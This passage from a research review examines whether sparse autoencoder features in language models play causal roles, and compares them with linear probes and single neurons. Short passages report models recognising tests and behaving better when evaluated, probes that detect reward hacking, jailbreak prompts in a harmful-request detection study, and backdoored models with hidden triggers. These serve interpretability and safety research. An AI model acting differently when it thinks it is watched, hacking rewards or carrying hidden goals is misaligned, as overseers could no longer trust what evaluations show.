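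In another toy model, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Only 50 of its 500 concepts affected the output, and SAEs recovered none of those 50 directions in any of 24 runs, even with a cosine threshold of 0.3. This result is doubtful because, in 64 dimensions, about one random direction in 130 would pass that threshold for a given concept, so even a random dictionary of a few hundred features would usually contain some matches. The absence of matches may come from how the test selected features for comparison.

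### The indirect-object task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests SAEs on a real language model, GPT-2 Small, doing a task that researchers already understood well. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model detects the repeated name, John, and copies the other one. Three attributes of the sentence matter: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first.

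Because the researchers knew these attributes, they could build a dictionary by hand. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. If an SAE does badly where this supervised dictionary does well, the failure is due to the SAE, not the task.

They first tested each dictionary as a whole. Let L be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, x̄ the average activation over the task, and e the reconstruction error:

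sufficiency = L(x̂) / L(x)

necessity = 1 − |L(x̄ + e) − L(x̄)| / |L(x) − L(x̄)|

Sufficiency is high if the model can do the task from the reconstruction alone. Necessity is high if adding the error e to x̄ does not improve the model's performance. L is about 3.3 in normal use. If, for example, it fell to 0.3 with x̄ and 0.9 with x̄ + e, necessity would be 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8. Standard SAEs did well on both measures when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text.

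The harder test was to change one attribute without changing the others. The researchers took two sentences that differed in one attribute, removed one feature from the first sentence's activation and added one from the second's. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the second sentence's real activation. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole activation.

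Standard SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at this test. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close, particularly when an algorithm could choose any of the active features. They did less well when the researchers chose the features that best tracked the attribute, which suggests that the feature with the best label isn't always the best one to edit. An SAE with frozen random directions did much worse, so the trained directions mattered.

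These results are encouraging for SAEs, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences, and the TopK ones had three active features at a time, equal to the number of attributes. In another test, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on the full training text of a small story-writing model. Even swapping eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised dictionary.

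The SAEs also divided up simple attributes in unexpected ways. For example, they often split the order of the two names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences with no obvious meaning in common, and the groups mostly didn't overlap. Ablating one feature could affect only its own group, so the feature would look unimportant in an average over all the sentences, even if the features together carried information that the model needs.

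## What interventions on features in language models have found

### Features for single words

Causal claims are simplest to test on features that respond to one word. If a feature fires only on "man", deleting it should change the logit of "man", which can be measured without judging whether the output fits a label. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features in public dictionaries for six language models, then deleted these single-word features one at a time.

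For the deletions, they chose features by comparing each feature's direction with the model's input embeddings, rather than by looking at activating examples, and kept those that matched one token much better than any other. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, removed each feature wherever it fired, and averaged the change in the logit of its matching token. The controls were features from the same dictionary that fired about as strongly but had no single matching token.

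Cho and colleagues tested 208 combinations of dictionary and layer. In 178 of them, deleting single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting controls did. The effect appeared in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but in only 9 of 26 layers with one set of SAEs for Gemma 3 1B. These tests concern the typical feature in a layer, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of word.

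| Type of word | Features | Average change in logit | Share that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

A fall of 0.522 in a word's logit lowers its odds against an unaffected word by about 41%, while a fall of 0.063 lowers them by 6%. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as deleting them in the first quarter, but the early deletions disrupted the layers that followed more.

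The experiment doesn't measure whether the model can still use the word "man" to predict what follows. When the feature fires on "man", the model is already predicting the next token, so a lower logit for "man" only makes it less likely to write "man" twice in a row.

Some of the effect also comes from the selection method. Gemma 2 models use the same numbers to represent a token at the input and to compute its logit at the output, so removing a direction that resembles a word's embedding directly lowers that word's logit. Cho and colleagues checked for this with a comparison group whose directions matched embeddings equally well. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine cases.

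Cho and colleagues' other main finding is that the results depend on the SAE family. After deleting a feature, they applied the model's final output step to the activation at that layer, ranked all tokens by the resulting logits, and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its old value. It did for 96% to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features in the Gemma 2 models. They conclude that other features make up for the loss of a LlamaScope feature.

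The "recovery" result is open to doubt because the word's rank was measured at the same layer as the deletion, before any later step could restore the word. A high figure therefore means only that the rank hardly moved. Llama 3.1 8B also uses separate embeddings for input and output, so removing a direction that matches a word's input embedding may do little to a rank computed with the output embedding, especially in early layers. Deleting the LlamaScope features did affect this model's final output, lowering the word's logit in 88% of cases and changing it by more than 0.1 in 70%.

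The comparison between SAE families also mixes differences between SAEs with differences between models. The abstract describes a difference on the same base model, but the main LlamaScope results come from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the GemmaScope results from Gemma models. Cho and colleagues made a fairer comparison using 627 words for which two families had features in the same Gemma model. BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than GemmaScope features did, but the two differed little in their effect on the word's rank. When they changed only the activation function at one layer, JumpReLU features had slightly more effect than TopK features. A feature's causal role can therefore vary between SAEs for the same model, so researchers who switch SAEs should repeat their ablations.

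### Self-correction and calibration

Two studies from 2026 tested features for more complex behaviour and got opposite results. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an unrelated feature while it answered practical questions. In one case, the question was how to calculate probability and the feature was about body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

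The model restarted like this in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers from the models they tested. To find features involved in self-correction, they shuffled normal answers so that each followed the wrong question, and looked for features that fired differently on the matched and mismatched pairs.

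Removing all 26 identified features cut restarts to 5.5% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing matched random features instead gave a success rate of 4.2%, not significantly different from the original 3.8%. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features also cut successful corrections, by 30% to 45% from a starting rate of 5.0%.

This is good evidence that the group contributes to self-correction, although on the original questions the model still made about three quarters of its successful corrections without it. About half of the features fired more on answers that were on topic, and removing either half had a similar effect, so the evidence doesn't support an obvious label such as "detects off-topic text". The model also doesn't need to detect steering to restart an answer. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it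 restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. The features may therefore help the model react to what it has already written.

The null result comes from *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026), which studied calibration on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy. The researchers chose 300 features that fired often enough and correlated with how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer.

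Removing one feature at a time changed the calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, and by between −0.005 and 0.028 points for the middle half of the features. Steering with the 50 to 300 features that had the largest effects didn't help either. With 128 features, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and calibration error rose by 0.14. Miao and colleagues conclude that the model spreads information about correctness over many features.

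| | Self-correction | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Features removed at once | 26 | 1 |
| Basis for choosing them | Different activity on matched and mismatched answers | Frequency, and correlation with correctness |
| Outcome | Share of answers with a restart | Average error over a set of questions |
| Random features for comparison | Three matched sets | None reported |

The number of features removed could explain much of the difference. If the 26 self-correction features contributed equally, removing one would lower the restart rate by about 0.07 percentage points. With 4,900 answers in each condition, the margin of error is about one point, so testing one feature at a time would not have detected the effect. If the effects of the 300 calibration features added up, removing them all would raise the calibration error by 3.75 points. Some features could duplicate or offset others, so the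 effects might not add up, and Miao and colleagues don't report removing all 300 together. Steering a group is a different test, because it is easier to damage a model's calibration than to improve it.

An average over many questions can also hide real effects, because a feature might make the model overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Miao and colleagues ran the model on edited reconstructions without adding the error back, so they tested the features in a slightly altered model. The lack of random controls matters less for a null result. The study is good evidence that none of these features controls calibration by itself, but it does not show what they do together.

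### Features that drive the output

Both studies chose features by the text on which they fired, which may be a poor guide to their effects. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, which can happen after many kinds of text. Its detection score was only 0.6, little better than guessing, but its effect on the output is easy to describe.

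Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes an easily explained property of the output. If a feature promotes words about reputation, for example, an explainer labelling it from activating examples would have to work out how the model decides that such a word is coming, which gets harder as models become more capable. Labelling the feature by its effect avoids this problem, and researchers can also use the label to predict what steering will do.

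Their intervention score compares text that the model writes with and without the feature altered:

S = average of [log P(label | altered text) − log P(label | normal text)]

Here P is the probability that the scorer gives to the label after the text. If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 100 after altered text, the score for that pair is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3.

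The researchers tested this on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Features from the trained SAE scored higher than those from an untrained one, and real labels scored higher than labels taken at random from other features, so the score responds to the match between label and effect. The score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. Features with poor labels based on activating text therefore tended to have slightly clearer effects, and some features that would normally count as unexplained had effects that were easy to describe. But because the correlation was slight, we can infer little about a feature's effect from its fuzzing score. Layer 32 is fairly late in the 42-layer model, so output features may be less common in earlier layers.

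As Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Arad and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Arad and colleagues concluded that SAEs are good for steering if researchers choose features by their effect on the output. Searching activating examples for "legal language" would tend to find features that recognise legal text, and steering one of those might do little to make the model write it.

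Gur-Arieh and colleagues used features' effects on the model's output to improve the features' labels. Liu and Deng (2026) report in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the group multiplied each feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's last activation into logits, then added the resulting information to the usual labelling process. The multiplication shows which words the feature promotes if later layers don't change its contribution. It takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on any text.

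Liu and Deng used the weights without an explainer. They counted how many features promote a coherent set of words. To pass, a feature's ten most promoted tokens had to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its influence had to be concentrated on few tokens. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 passed. This share depends on thresholds that the researchers set using one layer of each model, but its pattern across layers was fairly similar with other thresholds. In the Gemma models, the share was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

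Liu and Deng tested these predictions by removing 100 such features per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the prompt on which each feature fired most strongly. The median change in the logit of the feature's top word was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features that fired at the same token and had directions of the same length.

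These effects are far larger than the averages that Cho and colleagues found for single words. The two studies used different features, but the choice of text probably explains part of the gap. Cho and colleagues averaged over every place where a feature fired, and a feature can strongly promote a word in its best example but make little difference in ordinary text.

### Features that direct attention

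About three quarters of the Gemma 2 features didn't promote a coherent set of words, but some of them may affect which tokens the model attends to. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and each token attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query.

Heads in the next layer read the activation to which a feature adds its direction, so the weights also show how the feature would influence attention. If feature i is active on one token and feature j on another, their contribution to the match is

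s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where q_i and k_j are the results of applying the head's query and key weights to the two directions, and d is their length. Liu and Deng used these scores to simulate how each feature would divide its attention among all the others. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten features would receive more than 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that would receive an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten features most drawn to it.

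In at least 93% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed attention in the predicted head more than removing a matched feature did, and the median effect was 43 to 2,161 times as large. For key hubs, the share was at least 88% and the median effect was 9 to 37 times as large. These large ratios are partly expected, because the researchers tested each specialist or hub in a head where its weights predicted a strong effect, while the matched feature had no such role.

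Features that nobody can label well from their activating text still have a measurable role in the model. Liu and Deng found that in the Gemma 2 models, features without a coherent set of words tended to have higher attention scores than those with one. This fits Smith's argument that a direction can have an exact role without a clear meaning. However, Liu and Deng measured the change in attention, not in the model's output, and a head might attend to a different token but still pass on much the same information.

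### Features that carry values and features that work like pointers

A feature can matter in every prompt but affect different words each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city belongs to, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word.

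One study looked for pointer-like features in three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule. It kept features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of examples, which left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. It then removed all the features in each set at once, keeping the reconstruction error, and measured accuracy on examples that the model had originally answered correctly. The table gives the results for the TopK SAE.

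| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with matched random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65% | 96% |
| Give the label assigned to a pair of words | 9 | 18% | 94% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47% | 96% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 73% | 98% |

For all three SAEs and all four tasks, removing the selected features reduced performance more than removing random ones. The drop was smallest for the standard SAE, even though its sets of selected features were at least as large as those of the other two. For example, removing 78 of its features left accuracy on the invented rules at 71%.

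The effects are large and the controls are good, so the model does rely on these groups of features. The results don't show that any one feature in a group is necessary, or that the groups serve only these tasks. A feature active before nearly every answer might help with many other predictions, and several of the selected features did recur across tasks. Hoang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the task they had chosen the features for.

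The researchers next removed features one at a time across many prompts and recorded the change in every logit. If a feature always has the same kind of effect, these lists of changes should point in about the same direction, even if the changes differ in size. Only three of the 239 pointer-like results met their standard for a single direction. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different logits in each.

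Hoang and colleagues found value-like features with an algorithm that selects features for changing a city's country without changing its other attributes. These features rarely had one consistent direction either; of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 (0.2%) did. In about 19%, the changes followed a simpler pattern, usually with several directions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like results. Removing a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one prompt and of other languages in another.

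The feature selection may exaggerate this inconsistency. The algorithm chose 12,900 features from the standard SAE, a fifth of the dictionary, which seems too many for all of them to represent countries. Features that clearly represent one country might have more consistent effects.

The result also does not necessarily conflict with Liu and Deng's, because Liu and Deng checked one word at the feature's strongest activation, while Hoang and colleagues compared all the logits across many prompts. Layer 12 is also near the middle of Gemma 2 2B, where relatively few features promote particular words directly and many later layers can still alter their effects.

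### Side effects of steering

Even when steering changes the intended concept, it may change others too. As Hoang and colleagues note, Durmus and colleagues had found by 2024 that interventions on features could change a model's behaviour in ways that the text activating those features didn't predict. Mueller and colleagues measured such side effects using sentences whose voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area they knew.

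By their activity, most features seemed to separate these properties well. Each tended to respond to only one, although the SAEs usually spread a property over about ten features. For each value, such as "past tense" or "science", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest normal strength. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much each property had changed:

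selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the values of other properties|

The table gives the averages for data in which the properties were nearly independent.

| SAE design | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between paired sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The sum covers at most nine other values, so the average side effect is at least 0.44 times the intended effect. Some features scored higher than the averages. In Pythia, the best TopK feature scored 1.01, so its intended effect was about as large as all its side effects combined.

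When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A side effect of the "science" feature on sentiment therefore comes from that feature alone, not from an interaction with the sentiment feature. Because the effects add, a researcher who measured each side effect could in principle cancel it by steering another feature the opposite way.

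These figures probably overstate the side effects of gentler steering, since five times a feature's maximum is far outside its normal range. Mueller and colleagues also picked the features that best detected each property, and Arad and colleagues' results suggest that those are often the wrong ones to steer. The main results come from probes rather than from text the model wrote, and a probe might register a change in sentiment just because the activation has become unusual. Still, the experiment is a clear case of features that responded to one concept affecting several.

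### Where a causal claim holds

The evidence for a causal role is strongest for features that promote particular words, especially in late layers. Researchers could predict which logit would change, and these features had larger effects than matched features did. The evidence also supports a causal role for the groups of features involved in self-correction and in the four prompt-based tasks, but only for each group as a whole, and it doesn't confirm the label of any one feature. For query specialists and key hubs, the evidence covers only their effect on attention in the next layer.

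The evidence for a single feature labelled with a broad concept, such as "legal language", is much weaker. Several features may share the concept, the feature's effect may vary between prompts, and steering it may also make the text more formal or more negative. To show that the model uses the feature to write legal text, a researcher would need to remove it alone and with related features, on many legal prompts, and check that the legal content changes more than the tone. None of these studies has done all of this for a broad concept.

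## How features compare with probes and single neurons

Some problems with SAE features come from the SAE itself, while others would affect any method that divides a network into parts and names them. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same questions about two older units, probes and single neurons: can people explain the unit, is its label reliable, how much does it cost, and does it affect what the model does?

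A linear probe estimates the probability that a concept is present from the activation vector x, using a direction w and a constant b:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

To build a probe for "legal language", a researcher collects legal passages and other passages, and training adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b until its probabilities match the researcher's labels. Someone therefore has to name the concept in advance. An SAE finds directions first, and the labels come afterwards. Neurons need no extra training because they are already part of the network.

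### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect prompts in which the user intends harm. They expected features to do well on unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts than a linear probe with thousands of free weights.

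The 4,046 training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. The team added jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply, to some of the harmful prompts. They also put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the text's words. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

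The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did much worse and didn't fit the training prompts. Probes with roughly 5 to 20 features fit them, but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

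The SAE caused part of this failure. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation. Some of the useful information was in the reconstruction error, so no choice of features could recover it.

The poor result for single features is harder to explain. "Harmful intent" may be a loose category that depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts. If so, even a perfect list of the model's own concepts might not contain it. The team suspected that several causes contributed, and became less sure that even an ideal SAE would beat a linear probe on this test.

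Probes can also have misleading labels. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. A probe trained on that data would have been labelled "harmful intent" while partly detecting punctuation, and it would still have scored well on similar prompts. The team corrected the formatting before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

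### A wider test with 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, because a single task can be unrepresentative. The tasks included whether a headline had run on the front page, whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of the results again come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, and trained a probe on those features.

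They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the raw activation: a linear probe, a linear probe on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. They imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score, and they judged that choice by its test score, because trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have been unfair. For example, if a linear probe scored 0.90 on both validation and test, while an SAE probe scored 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test, the practitioner would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.02 lower than the linear probe's.

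With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, or by making one answer as rare as 5%. The practitioner picked SAE probes on up to 40 of these harder tasks, but the average test score still didn't improve. Flipping up to half of the training labels didn't give SAE probes an advantage over linear probes either.

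Eight tasks had test examples that differed from the training data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Linear probes usually did better on these tasks too, but the feature labels helped show what had gone wrong. In a task about whether a sentence contains "living room", the top eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, and a probe that used only the top-ranked feature gained 0.024 in AUC on the changed text.

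These results are strong evidence against using SAE features to detect a concept when labelled examples are available. A probe also takes very little compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) described probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on the measure used to reward it.

### Steering towards a named concept

The best-known comparison for steering is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Given an instruction and a named concept, a language model writes one response that only follows the instruction and another that also includes the concept. On this benchmark, SAE features steered worse than a set of simple baselines.

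Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result underrates SAEs. They selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and steering with these features came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. This suggests that many useful directions were already in the dictionary but the original selection missed them. That fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the features useful for steering towards a concept are rarely the ones that detect it.

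A supervised procedure needs the concept in advance, so it gives up the SAE's main advantage over a probe. Jørgensen and Hansen report that a version of their procedure using only its interpretability-based parts chose features that were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. For anyone who wants to trust a label, this result is more important than the supervised one.

Simple methods have also done at least as well as SAE features in practice. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, which raised the rate to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it.

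Like a feature, a probe direction may detect something but fail to control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues studied 16 models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to catch such models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

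### Finding concepts nobody thought to name

All of these tests start with a concept that someone could name. Defenders of SAEs reply that features are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Google DeepMind's team agrees, and gives as examples the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about an entity, signs that a model plans ahead, and the extraction of a hidden goal. In the hidden-goal case, researchers trained a model to have a secret aim and asked colleagues who hadn't been told the aim to find it. The researchers knew the right answer, so a plausible but wrong one wouldn't pass.

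A probe can detect only the property it was trained to predict. In the most direct comparison of probes and features, a study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found the counting mechanism only after they switched from probes to features.

The question marks in Alpaca were a smaller discovery of the same kind. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without using an SAE, by looking at the ordinary text that a linear probe scored highest. Their method still requires training a probe on the flawed data first, whereas a researcher can browse an SAE's features without doing so.

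SAEs now have competitors at open-ended discovery too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. It needs no separate labelling step, but its training, like an SAE's, rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

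### Judging a neuron by what it adds

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Jermyn gave neurons a median interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored well below SAE features. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that earlier researchers had asked the wrong question about neurons.

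The neurons in this debate belong to the MLP, a block in each layer that processes every token separately. In most current language models, a neuron's strength a is the product of two readings of the activation x, and the neuron then adds a fixed vector w, scaled by a:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution = a·w

SiLU outputs almost zero for very negative inputs, so the first reading works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second reading determines how strongly the neuron fires and with which sign. The neuron can therefore add either w or −w, and some researchers label these two "poles" separately.

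A neuron contributes its activation times a vector, just as an SAE feature contributes its strength times its direction. But the neuron's vector comes from the model's own weights, so it doesn't vary between SAE training runs. The contributions of all the neurons also add up to the block's output exactly, so there is no reconstruction error.

A neuron can look polysemantic to a rater who sees only the texts it fires on, even when it has the same effect on the output each time. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, point out that the neuron's automated label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John.

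Researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

This doesn't contradict Paulo and colleagues, whose detection and fuzzing scores measure whether a label predicts when a unit fires. The "John" neuron could score badly on both and still have a clear function. Only two of Jermyn's five judgements concerned the words a unit promotes, so that rubric also favoured units that respond to one kind of text. SAE features should also be judged by their effects on the output, since some with poor labels have clear effects.

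The 1% figure depends on how the researchers read a neuron's output. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. The lens averages the effects of small changes over many tokens, and some tokens add enough noise to corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Because the lens returns words, it is also poorly suited to units like the line counters, whose function isn't to promote a concept.

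### Goodfire's tests of neuron labels

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. They traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings by function into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

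Agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Detection: a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: predictions from the description, used in place of the neuron's strong activations, repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that could be repaired.
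- Synthesis: a model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

In an invented example of simulation, removing a neuron raises the model's loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that increase can be recovered. A score of 73% means that predictions based on the description recover about 0.058. This score is better evidence than a plain correlation because it gives the most weight to activations that affect the model's loss. Synthesis is also a demanding test because it requires generating new text rather than choosing between stored passages.

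The 95% accuracy overstates how well the labels work. A vague label such as "legal language" can easily separate contracts from random text but fail to separate them from wills. The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires strongly on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest, the judge will flag 95 of the 100 and 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

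Random directions are another important comparison. Tigges and colleagues use them as baselines in their analysis of what neurons do. They matter for label tests too, because some random units get good labels, as Korznikov and colleagues found with random SAE encoders. A neuron label is evidence of something special about neurons only if it scores better than labels for random directions in the same model, on the same text.

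testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader concern about the choice of text. People want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in situations its developers didn't foresee, and a label that works on familiar text may fail there. This applies to SAE labels too, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already seen it happen to neurons in BERT.

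### How many neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, also at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

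The 90% comes from preliminary audits by people who favour neurons, and it depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responded only to "iy" early in training, later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Only a lenient rater would say that each of these neurons has one job. Cammarata acknowledges that such judgements affect the figure and treats it as a rough guide. The DECODE experts differed in strictness in much the same way, so their 43% to 46% of noisy features can't be compared with the 2% to 4% here.

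Cammarata also disputes the superposition hypothesis, mainly with evidence from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, but not to the size or training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. If superposition isn't what made neurons hard to interpret, there is less reason to train an SAE, but results from an image network can't settle the question for language models.

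Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) asked how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the increase in loss within the same limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

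A complete account of one token involves too many units for anyone to read, even with perfect labels, but explaining a single behaviour can take far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

### Detection and steering with neurons

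Huang and colleagues (2023) ran causal tests on neurons and got discouraging results, even for neurons with good labels. In the second Anthropic post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their outputs as well as by the text that activates them. An agent or a simple search used the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, along with the neuron's automated label and Jacobian-lens words.

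The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons have much the same disadvantage as SAE features in detection, where a trained probe usually works better if someone can name the concept and collect examples of it.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, a task that defenders of SAEs say SAEs are needed for, and found that the neurons helped an auditor. Neurons have a practical advantage for this task because they largely keep their functions through fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the same neuron before and after.

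### Which limits are shared

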